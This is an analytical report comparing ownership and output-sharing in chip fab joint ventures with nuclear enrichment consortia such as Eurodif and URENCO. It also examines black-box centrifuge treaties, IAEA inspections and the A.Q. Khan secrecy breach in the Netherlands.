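TSMC's joint ventures in Japan and Germany are better described as TSMC plants with minority investors. TSMC owns 73% of the Kumamoto company, where its partners include Sony and the car parts maker Denso. It owns 70% of the Dresden company, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The minority investors are also likely customers, but neither venture appears to divide its output into fixed shares as Eurodif did. Investors share profits and losses in proportion to their stakes.

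The minority investors in TSMC's Kumamoto and Dresden companies have mostly shared losses so far. The Kumamoto company lost NT$9.8 billion in 2025 on revenue of NT$14.8 billion, according to TSMC's annual report. The minority investors' share of that loss was about NT$2.7 billion, or $86 million. The Dresden company had no revenue yet and made a small loss.

Governments have helped pay for both plants without becoming shareholders. Germany's aid for Dresden, which the European Commission approved in 2024, is €5 billion, about half of the expected cost. In return, the governments set building deadlines and other conditions in their grant agreements. This arrangement is simpler than joint ownership and leaves TSMC in charge of the technology and sales.

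Both plants also make older chips than an AI fab would, so their early losses are weak evidence of how a 2-nanometre plant would do. TSMC's wholly owned Arizona company, which makes more advanced chips, earned NT$16.1 billion in 2025.

#### Rapidus

In February 2026 the Japanese state invested ¥100 billion in Rapidus and 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, according to *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. The state added ¥150 billion in June, which brought the total to ¥424.95 billion, or about $2.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). The state had by then provided 59% of the share capital. In October the industry ministry said it planned to invest another ¥400 billion over three years, mainly to make banks more willing to lend, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

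Shares are the smaller part of the state's support. Total state funding for Rapidus had reached ¥2.6 trillion by June, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The plan also calls for ¥1 trillion of private share capital and more than ¥2 trillion in private loans, some with state guarantees. Rapidus had raised about ¥175 billion of that share capital.

Rapidus has many shareholders, but they don't hold offtake shares like Eurodif's. According to the ministry's outline, it will look for customers on the open market, starting with designers of custom chips for AI data centres. It was in talks with more than 60 companies in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*. In July it still had no customer committed to buying in volume (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). Eurodif, by contrast, had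 buyers for its whole output before it started building.

| Venture | Owners | How they share the output | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSMC | NXP 61%, TSMC 39% | Together they must buy at least 70% of capacity | Eurodif |
| Kioxia and SanDisk | Kioxia 50.1%, SanDisk 49.9% | Half each, and SanDisk pays half the fixed costs regardless | Eurodif |
| Intel and Micron, 2006–2019 | Micron 51%, Intel 49% at the start | Roughly in proportion to investment | Eurodif |
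| Kumamoto | TSMC 73%, minority investors 27% | No apparent fixed shares | One company's plant |
| Dresden | TSMC 70%, three companies 10% each | No apparent fixed shares | One company's plant |
| Rapidus | Japanese state and more than 30 companies | Open market | A national company |

All three ventures that resemble Eurodif were partnerships between chip companies that knew how to use the output. A state has little direct use for wafers, so it would have to pass its share to a company that designs AI chips, or order its own chips and find a data centre to run them. If its designers preferred to buy from TSMC, the state would still owe its part of the fab's fixed costs.

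### Why the timing looks good

A new fab would enter a market with too few advanced chips. TSMC expects its dollar sales to grow by 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Apple has booked more than half of TSMC's first 2-nanometre capacity, and TSMC's chairman expects demand to exceed supply until at least 2027, according to Huxiu's *日赚17亿，台积电还担心钱不够花* (2026). Rapidus estimates that supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10–30% short in 2030. (It has an obvious interest in saying so, although the industry ministry says that other sources show a gap of similar size.)

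State money can also lower the cost of each wafer. The United States now gives a tax credit of 35% for qualifying investment in chip plants, up from 25% in 2025. If the whole $28 billion in the example qualified, the credit would be worth $9.8 billion and would cut the cost of a wafer at full use from $14,000 to about $10,700. Governments that own a fab could go further and accept a low return on their shares in exchange for secure supply.

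The plant could become obsolete, but that risk is easy to exaggerate because a chip process can keep earning money long after newer ones arrive. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, and in the first half of 2026 that node still brought in 34% of its wafer revenue, more than the newer 3-nanometre node. Its 28-nanometre process, which is about fifteen years old, brought in another 7%. Once the owners in the example had written off their machines, a wafer would cost them less than $5,000 to make. If the fab survived its first five years, it could then sell older chips profitably at much lower prices.

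### What could still sink it

A shortage in 2026 does not help a fab that opens in 2029. *GATE* (2025) cites a review of 635 projects in which fabs normally took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Before construction, the states would have to negotiate their agreement, choose a site and obtain a manufacturing process. TSMC plans to start volume production of 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, so a consortium that began with 2 nanometres today would probably open a generation behind. Demand might also fall short, as it did for Eurodif, whose partners relied on forecasts that turned out far too high. Investors were already worrying in October 2026 that AI spending might not last.

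TSMC has about 72.5% of the world market for making other companies' chips and expects a share of more than 95% at 2 nanometres. It can offer buyers a proven yield and more capacity in the same process if their product sells well. According to its annual report, it also made chips for 534 customers in 2025, which helps keep its fabs busy when one market weakens. A consortium making only AI chips would have no other markets to make up for a fall in AI demand.

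The most important customers are few and mostly American. Ten companies accounted for 84% of the money that customers owed TSMC in June 2026, and customers based in the United States provided 76% of its revenue in the first half of the year. A group of countries that excluded the United States could struggle to find enough orders for even an excellent fab, unless several large American chip designers signed contracts before construction began.

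The owners could raise costs themselves. Each government would want some of the construction work, equipment orders and jobs, as France did at Tricastin. Japan already expects Rapidus to buy from domestic suppliers, train workers and help the regional economy. If such demands added 10% to the cost of the $28 billion fab, each wafer would cost about $930 more. Choosing a site for political reasons can be expensive too. TSMC's plants outside Taiwan will reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and perhaps by three or four within a few years. TSMC can bear that because it still makes most of its chips in Taiwan, but a consortium might make all of its chips at the expensive site.

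On balance, the figures suggest that the states would do better to fund the fab and have an experienced chipmaker run it. The chipmaker would bring a working process, which would remove the research bill and much of the risk of a poor yield. TSMC has said it might accept a similar arrangement. It is discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk plans to build, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said various forms of cooperation were possible as long as TSMC ran the plant. The states would then resemble Eurodif's foreign partners, with a claim on the output but little say in how the plant worked.

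Governments might even secure capacity without owning any part of a fab. Under a 1987 agreement, Taiwan's government may use up to 35% of TSMC's capacity, provided this does not harm TSMC's commitments to its customers. The government was not using that right in June 2026. The condition makes the right weakest in a shortage, when a government would most want it. An offtake share in a joint fab would be firmer, but the state would have to pay for it every year.

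### Limiting supply and covering costs

Some people want states to control fabs in order to slow the growth of AI computing power. A jointly owned fab would be awkward to use this way, because limiting its output would raise the cost of each chip. URENCO and Eurodif did not face this problem because their founders wanted to expand supply.

Suppose the owners in the example agreed to use only half of their capacity. Each wafer would cost $24,000 instead of $14,000. If they could sell at $30,000, before interest and research costs, their yearly profit would fall like this:

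Full use: 600,000 × ($30,000 − $14,000) = $9.6 billion

Half use: 300,000 × ($30,000 − $24,000) = $1.8 billion

The limit would therefore cost them $7.8 billion a year. They would also be under constant pressure to relax it, because every additional wafer would bring in $26,000 more than it cost to make. A government facing a budget deficit, or an owner whose AI companies were short of chips, would have a strong reason to ask for a higher limit.

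Giving up sales might achieve very little, because customers that the joint fab turned away could go to TSMC. Wei told analysts that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. Even if existing fabs were full, a competitor could add capacity in about two years. To reduce the world's supply, the owners would need an agreement that covered every maker of advanced chips, and such an agreement would not require a jointly owned fab.

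If a limit did cover the whole industry, scarcity would raise prices, perhaps enough to cover the cost of the idle machines. In the example, the price of a wafer would have to rise from $30,000 to $56,000 to restore the owners' profit. The fabs would then be acting as a cartel, and AI companies and countries outside the group would pay the higher prices. Those countries would then have a strong reason to build their own fabs.

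States that wanted restraint could limit the number of fabs they built instead of leaving a finished one half empty. If a plant with half the capacity cost half as much, it would still make wafers for $14,000 at full use. In practice, losing some economies of scale would raise the cost per wafer, but by much less than running a large plant at half capacity. The owners could also openly pay to keep some capacity idle for emergencies. Keeping a fifth of the fab in reserve would cost them $1.2 billion a year.

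A fab can also run at full capacity while its owners control who gets the chips, much as URENCO's governments control its exports. The owners could sell only to data centres that accepted inspections or limits on how they trained AI models. That would not reduce total computing power, but it would give the owners some influence over its use without making their own chips more expensive.

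## How co-owners were kept from the enrichment technology

URENCO's three founding states shared both the plants and what they learned about the centrifuge, and they protected that knowledge under common rules.

Eurodif's foreign shareholders did not get access to the enrichment technology. Decades later, plants in the United States and France began to use centrifuges developed from URENCO's, under treaties that let the operators run the machines but not study them. An arrangement like this, in which a plant's operator or co-owner uses equipment without access to its design or manufacture, is called a black box.

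### What URENCO's founders shared

The Treaty of Almelo gave each member equal access to developments in centrifuge technology, according to the IAEA expert group. In the late 1970s and 1980s, each of the three countries could design and make centrifuges and build and run a plant, and they also mixed their staff. West Germany had political concerns about enriching uranium at home, so it put its first capacity in a plant in the Netherlands. The two countries owned the plant jointly, and an international team ran it.

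Partners who share secrets need to agree on what is secret, because a thief will target the country with the weakest rules. On the day they signed the Treaty of Almelo, the three governments also signed an interim agreement on security and classification (grading information by how secret it is), which Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen de Regeringen van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (2005) lists among related treaties. A common policy meant that a drawing classified as secret in one country was secret in all three.

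When the partners merged their businesses in 1993, the new company concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. Each country kept its right to the technology but no longer had all the people and factories needed to use it alone. The IAEA group thought a country that left could keep its existing plant running, but would have great difficulty making centrifuges for new capacity and restarting research. The division of labour therefore gave the partners some protection against a departing member, which the treaty's exit clause did not provide.

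### The secret of Eurodif's barriers

Only France knew how to make Eurodif's barriers, and a country that could not make good ones could not copy the plant.

Genton noted that a French site made the secret easier to protect. Tricastin probably helped more than he spelled out, because it adjoined Pierrelatte, where France already used the same process for its weapons programme. 440 Pierrelatte employees transferred to Eurodif, so almost half of the new plant's permanent staff of about 900 could have worked with the process before. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran could own shares and take fuel without sending engineers to learn how the barriers worked.

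The foreign partners may still have learned something. The agreement of March 1980 included promises about how they would use any parts of the process technology they had seen through the project. Genton did not say what these parts might be. Companies outside France received about a quarter of the plant's orders, so some foreign engineers must have known a good deal about particular equipment, but a company could supply pumps or pipes without knowing how to make a barrier.

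The IAEA group considered Eurodif the better model for preventing the spread of enrichment technology, because the host country kept control of management, operations and technology. It also recognized that other countries might not want to join such a company for the same reason. The arrangement suits a state that wants fuel on reasonable terms and has little interest in running the plant or learning from it.

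### How a black box works

France could keep the whole diffusion plant at home and under its own management. URENCO faced a harder problem when it wanted to put centrifuges in plants abroad, where they would stay for years. The solution was to separate the company that makes centrifuges from the companies that use them.

URENCO did this in 2003 by moving its centrifuge business into ETC, which it later shared with Areva. A plant that uses ETC's machines works like this:

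1. ETC designs the centrifuges and makes their parts in its own factories.
2. Its staff carry out the final assembly at the enrichment plant and install the machines.
3. The operator feeds uranium gas into the groups of connected machines and collects the enriched product and the tails.
4. The outer casings stay closed. The machines need no maintenance, so the operator has no routine reason to open one.

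The last step depends on centrifuges running untouched for years, which makes them unusually easy to keep secret. If they needed new parts every few months, the operator would have to train its own technicians to work inside them or keep ETC's people on site permanently. ETC, URENCO or Orano may still provide technical support at a plant.

Under the treaties for the French and American plants, "classified information" includes any information built into centrifuge equipment, as well as drawings and documents. An unauthorised person who looked inside a centrifuge would therefore be seeing classified information.

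### France buys half of the manufacturer

Areva owned half of ETC but gained no right to its designs. The four governments agreed the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005 and in force a year later. Under Article VII, the governments must ensure that ETC's direct and indirect shareholders do not get classified information because of their shares (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2007).

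The rule applies to both owners, so owning half of ETC doesn't give URENCO automatic access either. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, noted that after ETC was created, URENCO's own plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands came to resemble black boxes in many respects. The three founding countries still had access to the technology, but the operators of their enrichment plants were now customers of the centrifuge manufacturer.

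Areva got a dependable supply of centrifuges without learning how to make them. A shareholder that cannot see the technology could worry that the manufacturer will favour someone else. Article II deals with this by entitling URENCO and Areva to as many centrifuges as each certifies that it needs. ETC may not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries.

France also accepted a research rule much like the one in the Treaty of Almelo and must offer any commercial centrifuge project to ETC first. The same rule binds the other three governments, URENCO and Areva. Without it, Areva could have used ETC's machines while France developed a replacement.

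Under Annex II of the treaty, anyone who wants to see information graded "confidential" or higher must have clearance from the relevant national security agency and need the information for their work. Citizens of countries outside the four are excluded unless a committee of the four governments agrees unanimously to admit them. Visitors to restricted areas need written accreditation in advance, and their hosts must be told which secret subjects may be discussed.

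None of these rules bars French citizens by name, and a French engineer with the right clearance and a real need for the information could apparently see it. Glaser nevertheless wrote that only the URENCO countries had access to ETC's technology. If that was true in practice, it probably depended on how the agencies applied the need-to-know rule and on who worked in ETC's design offices.

In a side letter to the treaty, which Tractatenblad reproduces, France agreed to apply the secrecy rules that the three founders had adopted under the Treaty of Almelo. The four governments would then write a common replacement. France also agreed to keep enrichment below 20% at any plant on its soil that used ETC's centrifuges.

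The European Commission approved the two owners' joint ownership of ETC on condition that they kept competing to sell enrichment. According to Urenco, a separate barrier bars each owner from learning commercially sensitive information about the other's enrichment business through ETC. For example, ETC's staff can know how many machines each owner has ordered, but must not tell the other.

### The American plants

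The founders had worked out most of these ideas earlier, for a project to build a plant in the United States. On 11 April 1990 they signed an agreement with the American government to protect centrifuge information during the project's first phase. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom* (1990).

The fuller Treaty of Washington followed on 24 July 1992. It came into force on 1 February 1995, according to the *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. Under the definitions in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), URENCO was to own the New Mexico plant with American companies. By 2011, however, the governments described the plant simply as URENCO's.

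By then Areva also wanted to build in the United States. The four European governments and the American government signed the Treaty of Paris on 24 February 2011 to cover future plants belonging to Areva or URENCO. The treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), excludes the existing New Mexico plant, which stays under the Treaty of Washington. It appears to cover the plant that Orano now wants to build at Oak Ridge.

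Under the Treaty of Paris, centrifuge technology that enters the United States from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may return to any of those three countries but may not go on to France. Technology that came from France may return only to France. French engineers therefore can't use an American plant to get information that the other three countries have not given them.

The American government has to see some of the classified technology because its Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants and must know enough about them to protect the information under American law. The Europeans send classified information to the commission first, and the commission protects it at least as strictly as they do. Article XI forbids the government to use the information for anything outside the agreement, including commercial purposes. The ban on commercial use matters because USEC still had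 a competing centrifuge project when the governments signed the treaty.

#### Secrets travelling back to Europe

American law classes much information about making nuclear material as "Restricted Data", even when a foreign company produces it. Data from a plant using European centrifuges could therefore become an American secret that its European owner was not allowed to see.

The governments solved this by letting data return to Europe if the Europeans already knew that kind of information. An annex to the Treaty of Paris describes how to check:

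1. The Europeans write a technology guide for each plant. It describes the classified data they expect the plant to produce, based on their experience elsewhere, including unusual faults and failed centrifuges.
2. An American citizen whom the commission has approved compares the plant's data with the guide before anyone sends the data to Europeans.
3. The commission periodically audits a broad random sample of what has gone out.
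4. If something looks new, the American government holds it back and consults the Europeans.

If, for example, the guide gives a range of 80 to 120 for some measure of performance and a machine in the American plant reaches 130, the reviewer must stop that figure from leaving the United States. The American government then tells the Europeans that it has found something unexpected, without giving the figure, and the Europeans try to show from their own records that they have seen such results before. If they cannot, the figure stays in the United States.

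The governments thought genuinely new data were only a remote possibility, but they still wrote several pages of rules about it. A black box can need a lot of administration when both the supplier and the host have secrets. The annex divides ETC's staff by nationality. ETC may not show French citizens data that are new to Areva, or show British, German or Dutch citizens data that are new to URENCO.

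The limits on use, transfer and disclosure continue after the treaty ends. They apply for as long as the equipment remains in the United States or under its control, unless all the governments agree that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work.

### What stays hidden and what an operator learns

The casing hides the rotor and the other internal parts, as well as evidence of how ETC made them. Glaser, in an analysis commissioned by the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, considered the manufacturing evidence more important. An operator who managed to see inside would learn part of the design, but not the manufacturing methods or the tolerances (how exact each part has to be), and reliable modern centrifuges depend on both.

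A competent operator can still learn a good deal without opening the casings. It can easily work out how the machines perform, including how much gas each one takes and how much separative work it does, even though the technology holders treat these figures as trade secrets. It also learns most of the principles behind the plant's layout because it has to run the plant, and its staff become good at running it over the years.

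Running a black-box plant therefore makes a company a better customer, and perhaps a better competitor in selling enrichment, but teaches it only a limited amount about building centrifuges. Glaser estimated from past programmes that a country needs about 15 to 20 years to go from starting research to having a working pilot plant, and that outside help seems to have saved only a few years. Experience of running a black-box plant would probably help most near the end, once the country had its own machines to connect. Glaser expected the early stages to become easier too, as ordinary industry adopted more of the necessary manufacturing techniques.

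#### Checking a plant without learning its secrets

International inspectors face a similar restriction. They need to know that a plant is not making weapons-grade uranium, but plant owners don't want them to study the centrifuges, and the inspectorates would rather their staff did not learn how to build one. For plants that enrich to 5% or less, the IAEA counts the uranium going in and coming out. Inspectors may also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, check seals and collect dust. Uranium particles in the dust can reveal enrichment above the declared level without anyone opening a machine.

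This method was available for the French and American black-box plants, but Glaser expected the IAEA to select few if any of the large new plants in nuclear-weapon states for inspection, because its budget was limited and states that already had the bomb were a low priority. The states that accepted black boxes therefore faced less checking than a non-nuclear-weapon state would have.

### Four levels of access

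The IAEA group divided access to technology into four levels: full access, know-how for assembly and maintenance, know-how for operation, and none. It warned that more access raises the risk of the technology spreading. It didn't assign URENCO or Eurodif a level, but each company's rules make its level fairly clear.

Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia is another example at the lowest level. Rosatom announced it in 2006 and allowed foreign members to own up to 49% between them. The centre buys enriched uranium from a separately owned plant next door, under a contract that the Russian government guarantees. Because another company owns the centrifuges, members cannot get access to them even in principle.

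| Level of access | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Full | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands |
| Assembly and maintenance | No clear case, because ETC assembles its own machines |
| Operation | Areva, now Orano, at Tricastin; URENCO's American plant; in many respects, URENCO's European plants since 2003 |
| None | Eurodif's foreign partners; foreign members of the Angarsk centre |

The second level is empty mainly because the machines need no maintenance. The owners of a technology that needed constant attention would have to either train the operator's staff or do all the work themselves.

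A partner can own part of an enrichment plant without having access to its technology. The IAEA group rated a partner's involvement separately from its access to the technology, on a scale that runs from buying fuel, through owning shares and helping to manage or operate the plant, to joint research and construction. URENCO's founders were at the top of both scales. Eurodif's partners owned nearly half of a plant whose central technology they could not examine. Areva owned half of the company that made the centrifuges and itself ran a large plant that used them, but it had no right to know how they were built.

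### What exclusion costs

Eurodif's foreign shareholders could not see the technology, so they had to trust France's judgement when it chose a replacement for diffusion. The IAEA group thought that partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable.

Areva was in a better position when it chose ETC's centrifuge. It could not study the design, but a buyer can judge a machine partly by its output and how often it fails, and URENCO had run centrifuges commercially for decades. An investor therefore most needs the figures on output and failures, which a supplier would like to keep secret. The supplier could share them with a partner in confidence without revealing how it makes the machines. They would help the partner judge the current model, but would be much less help in predicting whether the next one would work.

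A partner excluded from the technology also depends on its supplier. Areva would have had to learn to use a different machine if it ordered replacements or extra capacity from a rival maker, so its right to be supplied by ETC was very important. Eurodif's partners had no similar right to be supplied with barriers, since France owned and controlled the only plant.

Some excluded states will decide to develop the technology themselves. Glaser calculated that if a country paid $500 per SWU for its own enrichment, four times the market price at the time, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. Many governments would consider that a reasonable price for independence. He concluded that arrangements in which a few states supply and the rest buy can last only if the buyers broadly support them.

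Iran's case suggests that secrecy alone is not enough to keep a co-owner from developing enrichment. France protected its diffusion barriers, and Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it no access to that technology. But by 2009 Iran was building its own plant using a different method, centrifuges, with help from the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, who had taken URENCO designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

### Black boxes among friends

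The black-box plants appear to have protected ETC's technology, but nobody had much reason to attack them. Glaser pointed out that ETC and Rosatom had sent such plants abroad only to recipients they trusted. ETC supplied France and the United States, and Russia had exported small plants to China since the 1990s. All three recipients already had nuclear weapons, so their suppliers had little to fear from them on that score. (URENCO's own plants in Germany and the Netherlands are the partial exception, but those two countries helped to invent the technology.)

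The recipients, France and the United States, also had their own enrichment industries and had done their own centrifuge research, so they had other ways to get what they wanted. Opening ETC's machines would have saved them some work but caused a serious quarrel with allies they relied on for much else. A rival state that badly wanted the technology and had no such friendship to lose might decide to open them.

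Eurodif is slightly better evidence, because most of its partners had no nuclear weapons and Iran's government became hostile to France. France seems to have kept its barrier technology secret. But it never sent the barriers to Iran or any other partner, so this mostly supports keeping the equipment at home.

In 2007 Germany proposed that a host country give the IAEA sovereign rights over a piece of land, where a group of other states would build an enrichment plant. None of them could own a majority, and one of the existing suppliers would provide the centrifuges as a black box. Glaser thought the plan was technically workable but was less sure that ETC or Rosatom would agree, since they would expose valuable trade secrets to partners they hardly knew and help create a competitor. No supplier has taken up the proposal.

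## How centrifuge secrets reached Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about URENCO's centrifuges in the early 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor. He went home at the end of 1975 and used what he knew to build an enrichment plant for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. URENCO had not yet supplied any centrifuges abroad as "black boxes", which the host country can use without access to the technology inside. URENCO's founders shared the technology under common secrecy rules that should have kept it from Khan. Dutch companies and officials failed to apply those rules at several points, and Britain and West Germany did not learn of the breach until 1979.

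### The wrong clearance

Khan studied in West Berlin and the Netherlands and earned his doctorate in Belgium, according to the Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory*. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for the Dutch partner in URENCO.

*Part 1*, the first post in a series on Khan based on archive documents, summarises a British government file on the affair. The file gives two accounts of his security clearance. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" material, and FDO gave him secret URENCO work through a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret material.

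The Dutch needed the Joint Committee's permission because Khan came from outside the three partner countries. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British parliament that nobody had asked for it (Hansard, 1979). A Dutch security officer later had to retire for not informing the committee.

Ordinary vetting would probably not have stopped Khan. In a January 2006 debate in the Dutch lower house, interior minister Johan Remkes said the Dutch had also checked with Belgium's security service, which had nothing on Khan. He added that someone in Khan's position in 2006 would normally face only a search of existing records.

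The British file shows a deeper problem with vetting, which was meant to establish whether a person could be trusted with state secrets. Officials assumed that anyone who passed could also see information useful for making a bomb. Few people then thought Pakistan might want one. Khan's nationality was a reason for caution only at the committee's approval step, so skipping that step was probably the most damaging mistake.

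### Sixteen days at Almelo

FDO lent Khan to the Almelo plant, where he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to produce there. He also spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box", and someone saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

Khan also got papers through FDO, which needed some Dutch reports on making centrifuge parts in English. He offered to have his wife translate them, FDO agreed, and he took them home, according to *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), a report by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO on a secret government inquiry. The reports were classified up to "confidential", one level above "restricted". FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed them for investigators.

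In mid-1975 Khan asked Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He also offered Veerman free trips to Pakistan. That year a security official at the economics ministry had Khan taken off centrifuge work. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner said in the 2006 debate that a limited investigation had found no reason to go further.

Khan stayed on FDO's payroll. Around the end of 1975 he went to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and never returned to his job. He wrote to former colleagues asking for more information about the centrifuges, and kept visiting the Netherlands.

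### Veerman's warnings

The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the state had treated Veerman, gives the clearest chronology of his warnings. In 1975 he twice called FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976, on a car journey, he told his manager he was surprised that a foreigner could see such information, but he kept his remarks general because the manager was on good terms with Khan.

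By September 1976 it was clear that Khan was not coming back. The parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting, where he detailed his suspicions in front of an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service. The surviving files show no further BVD interview with him until July 1979, after the affair had become public.

In the summer of 1977, Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph classified items. Veerman told police in 1980 that FDO wanted Khan's letters and, when he refused to hand them over, told him to burn them or throw them away. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Beslissing op klacht*, the minister's decision on a complaint by Veerman, quotes this statement. In October 1977, FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978.

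Veerman also told police that he had warned his managers while Khan still worked at FDO, but the Dutch government's 1979 inquiry dated his first warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left. His anonymous calls probably explain much of the difference. If he made them in 1975, as the 2021 review accepts, he raised the alarm before Khan left but gave his name and the details only later.

In 1986 the Dutch ombudsman found that Veerman's dismissal was not directly linked to what he had told the security service, but in July 2020 the Dutch whistleblower authority found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports. The second finding is better evidence about FDO's motives because the authority was examining the employer's conduct, while the ombudsman was examining the security service's.

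Veerman died in February 2021, before the ministry finished its review. He had said that police and security officers questioned him about 30 times and pressured him to keep quiet. The ministry found records of three interviews with the security service and no sign of intimidation, but the court file on Khan had disappeared and few witnesses remained. The minister rejected the complaint but acknowledged that Veerman had done his civic duty.

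### Britain and West Germany find out

In 1979 the German television channel ZDF reported on Khan's work in the Netherlands and Pakistan's interest in centrifuges. In April of that year Britain asked for a full report to the Joint Committee. The Dutch gave the committee an interim account in June, and their full report reached London in October. Lamont said the Dutch had not told the committee at the time that Khan had left for Pakistan, and had not reported the apparent breach of security until long after it happened. He said they had not satisfactorily explained the delay.

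In January 1980 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told parliament that one question in the Dutch report was how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard 1980). Donner later argued that the evidence became strong enough for a prosecution only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. That may explain why nobody charged Khan earlier, but not why the Dutch didn't tell their partners. The rules required them to report an apparent breach, and a request to photograph secret drawings was surely one.

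Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who pressed the government hardest, thought the delay had helped Pakistan buy equipment. He argued that British officials might have realised why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which set the speed of a centrifuge's motor, if the Dutch had told them about Khan sooner. Britain restricted exports of these inverters in November 1978, before it asked the Dutch about Khan, but earlier notice might still have brought the controls forward by a year or two.

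### What is still disputed

In October 1979 an official Dutch working group completed the main inquiry. The government sent parliament an edited version in February 1980 and published the fuller text only in December 2005, as the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive on Dutch nuclear history, quotes the 1980 version. It compares with the later accounts as follows:

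| Account | Main finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch working group, 1979–80 | No proof that Khan deliberately took or passed on secrets, but Pakistan plausibly gained sensitive knowledge through him | The 1980 version left out the newest Dutch centrifuge |
| British government file, up to October 1979 | Dutch security failures gave Khan his access | One partner's view of another's mistakes |
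| Whistleblower authority, 2020 | FDO plausibly dismissed Veerman for his reports | No power to examine the state's conduct |
| Interior ministry, 2021 | No evidence that the state harmed Veerman | Lost records, and the ministry is responsible for the security service |

#### When Khan began to collect information

The British file records no grounds to believe that Khan was gathering secrets for Pakistan from 1972 to 1974. *Part 1* suggests that India's 1974 nuclear test may have prompted him to start. However, his employer let him take classified papers home, so it was poorly placed to notice what he did with them. His request to Veerman shows that he was collecting secrets by mid-1975, and he may have started earlier.

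#### Which designs he saw

The working group's first report, from July 1979, concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including the 4-M, then the most modern Dutch model. An annex lists his 4-M assignments, which included translating reports, studying metals and testing welds in the pipes between machines. He therefore certainly knew a good deal about the 4-M, but the list does not show how much he took to Pakistan.

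The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel reports that other accounts credit Khan with knowledge of three more designs, CNOR, SNOR and the German G-2. In the 2006 debate Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, said that Khan had probably taken no blueprints. He thought Khan had mostly reconstructed the machines from what he had learned, because he later had to ask former colleagues for details. Those requests show that Khan's information was incomplete, but he could still have had drawings of some parts.

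#### Whether the CIA protected him

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio that the Netherlands had let Khan go at the CIA's request. He said the Americans wanted to follow Khan and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reported that the claim covered both 1975 and 1986. A US State Department spokesman declined to comment, saying the events were long past.

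Donner told parliament that, judging by the transcript, Lubbers had only been speculating. Remkes said the security service knew of no such request, but he would not deny that it had discussed Khan with foreign services. Nobody has produced a document that settles the matter.

The Dutch prosecution of Khan added to the suspicion. In November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1986. His court file later went missing. According to Dawn, the judge who had sentenced him thought Lubbers's story might explain why. Government archive inspectors concluded that the court had probably destroyed the file under its normal rules, though they could not rule out that someone had borrowed it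 and never returned it.

Even if Lubbers was right, the CIA's request would explain only why the Dutch didn't arrest Khan. FDO had already given him secret work without the Joint Committee's approval.

### What Pakistan gained and what it still had to buy

Brinkhorst thought Khan's most useful gains were his knowledge of URENCO's suppliers and his contacts with them. A country with little industry could not make many of the parts, but Khan knew which European companies could. The working group concluded that he had saved Pakistan considerable time in setting up a pilot enrichment plant.

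Pakistan still had to buy a great deal. In 1976, through its embassy in Bonn, it ordered 6,200 tubes of a special hard steel from the Dutch company Van Doorne's Transmissie. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) reported that the company kept shipping them despite spoken and written warnings from the Dutch government. The company's manager replied that they were common tubes that could be ordered anywhere. A Dutch official admitted that exporters of steel tubing did not generally need a licence, and a court acquitted the company in 1984.

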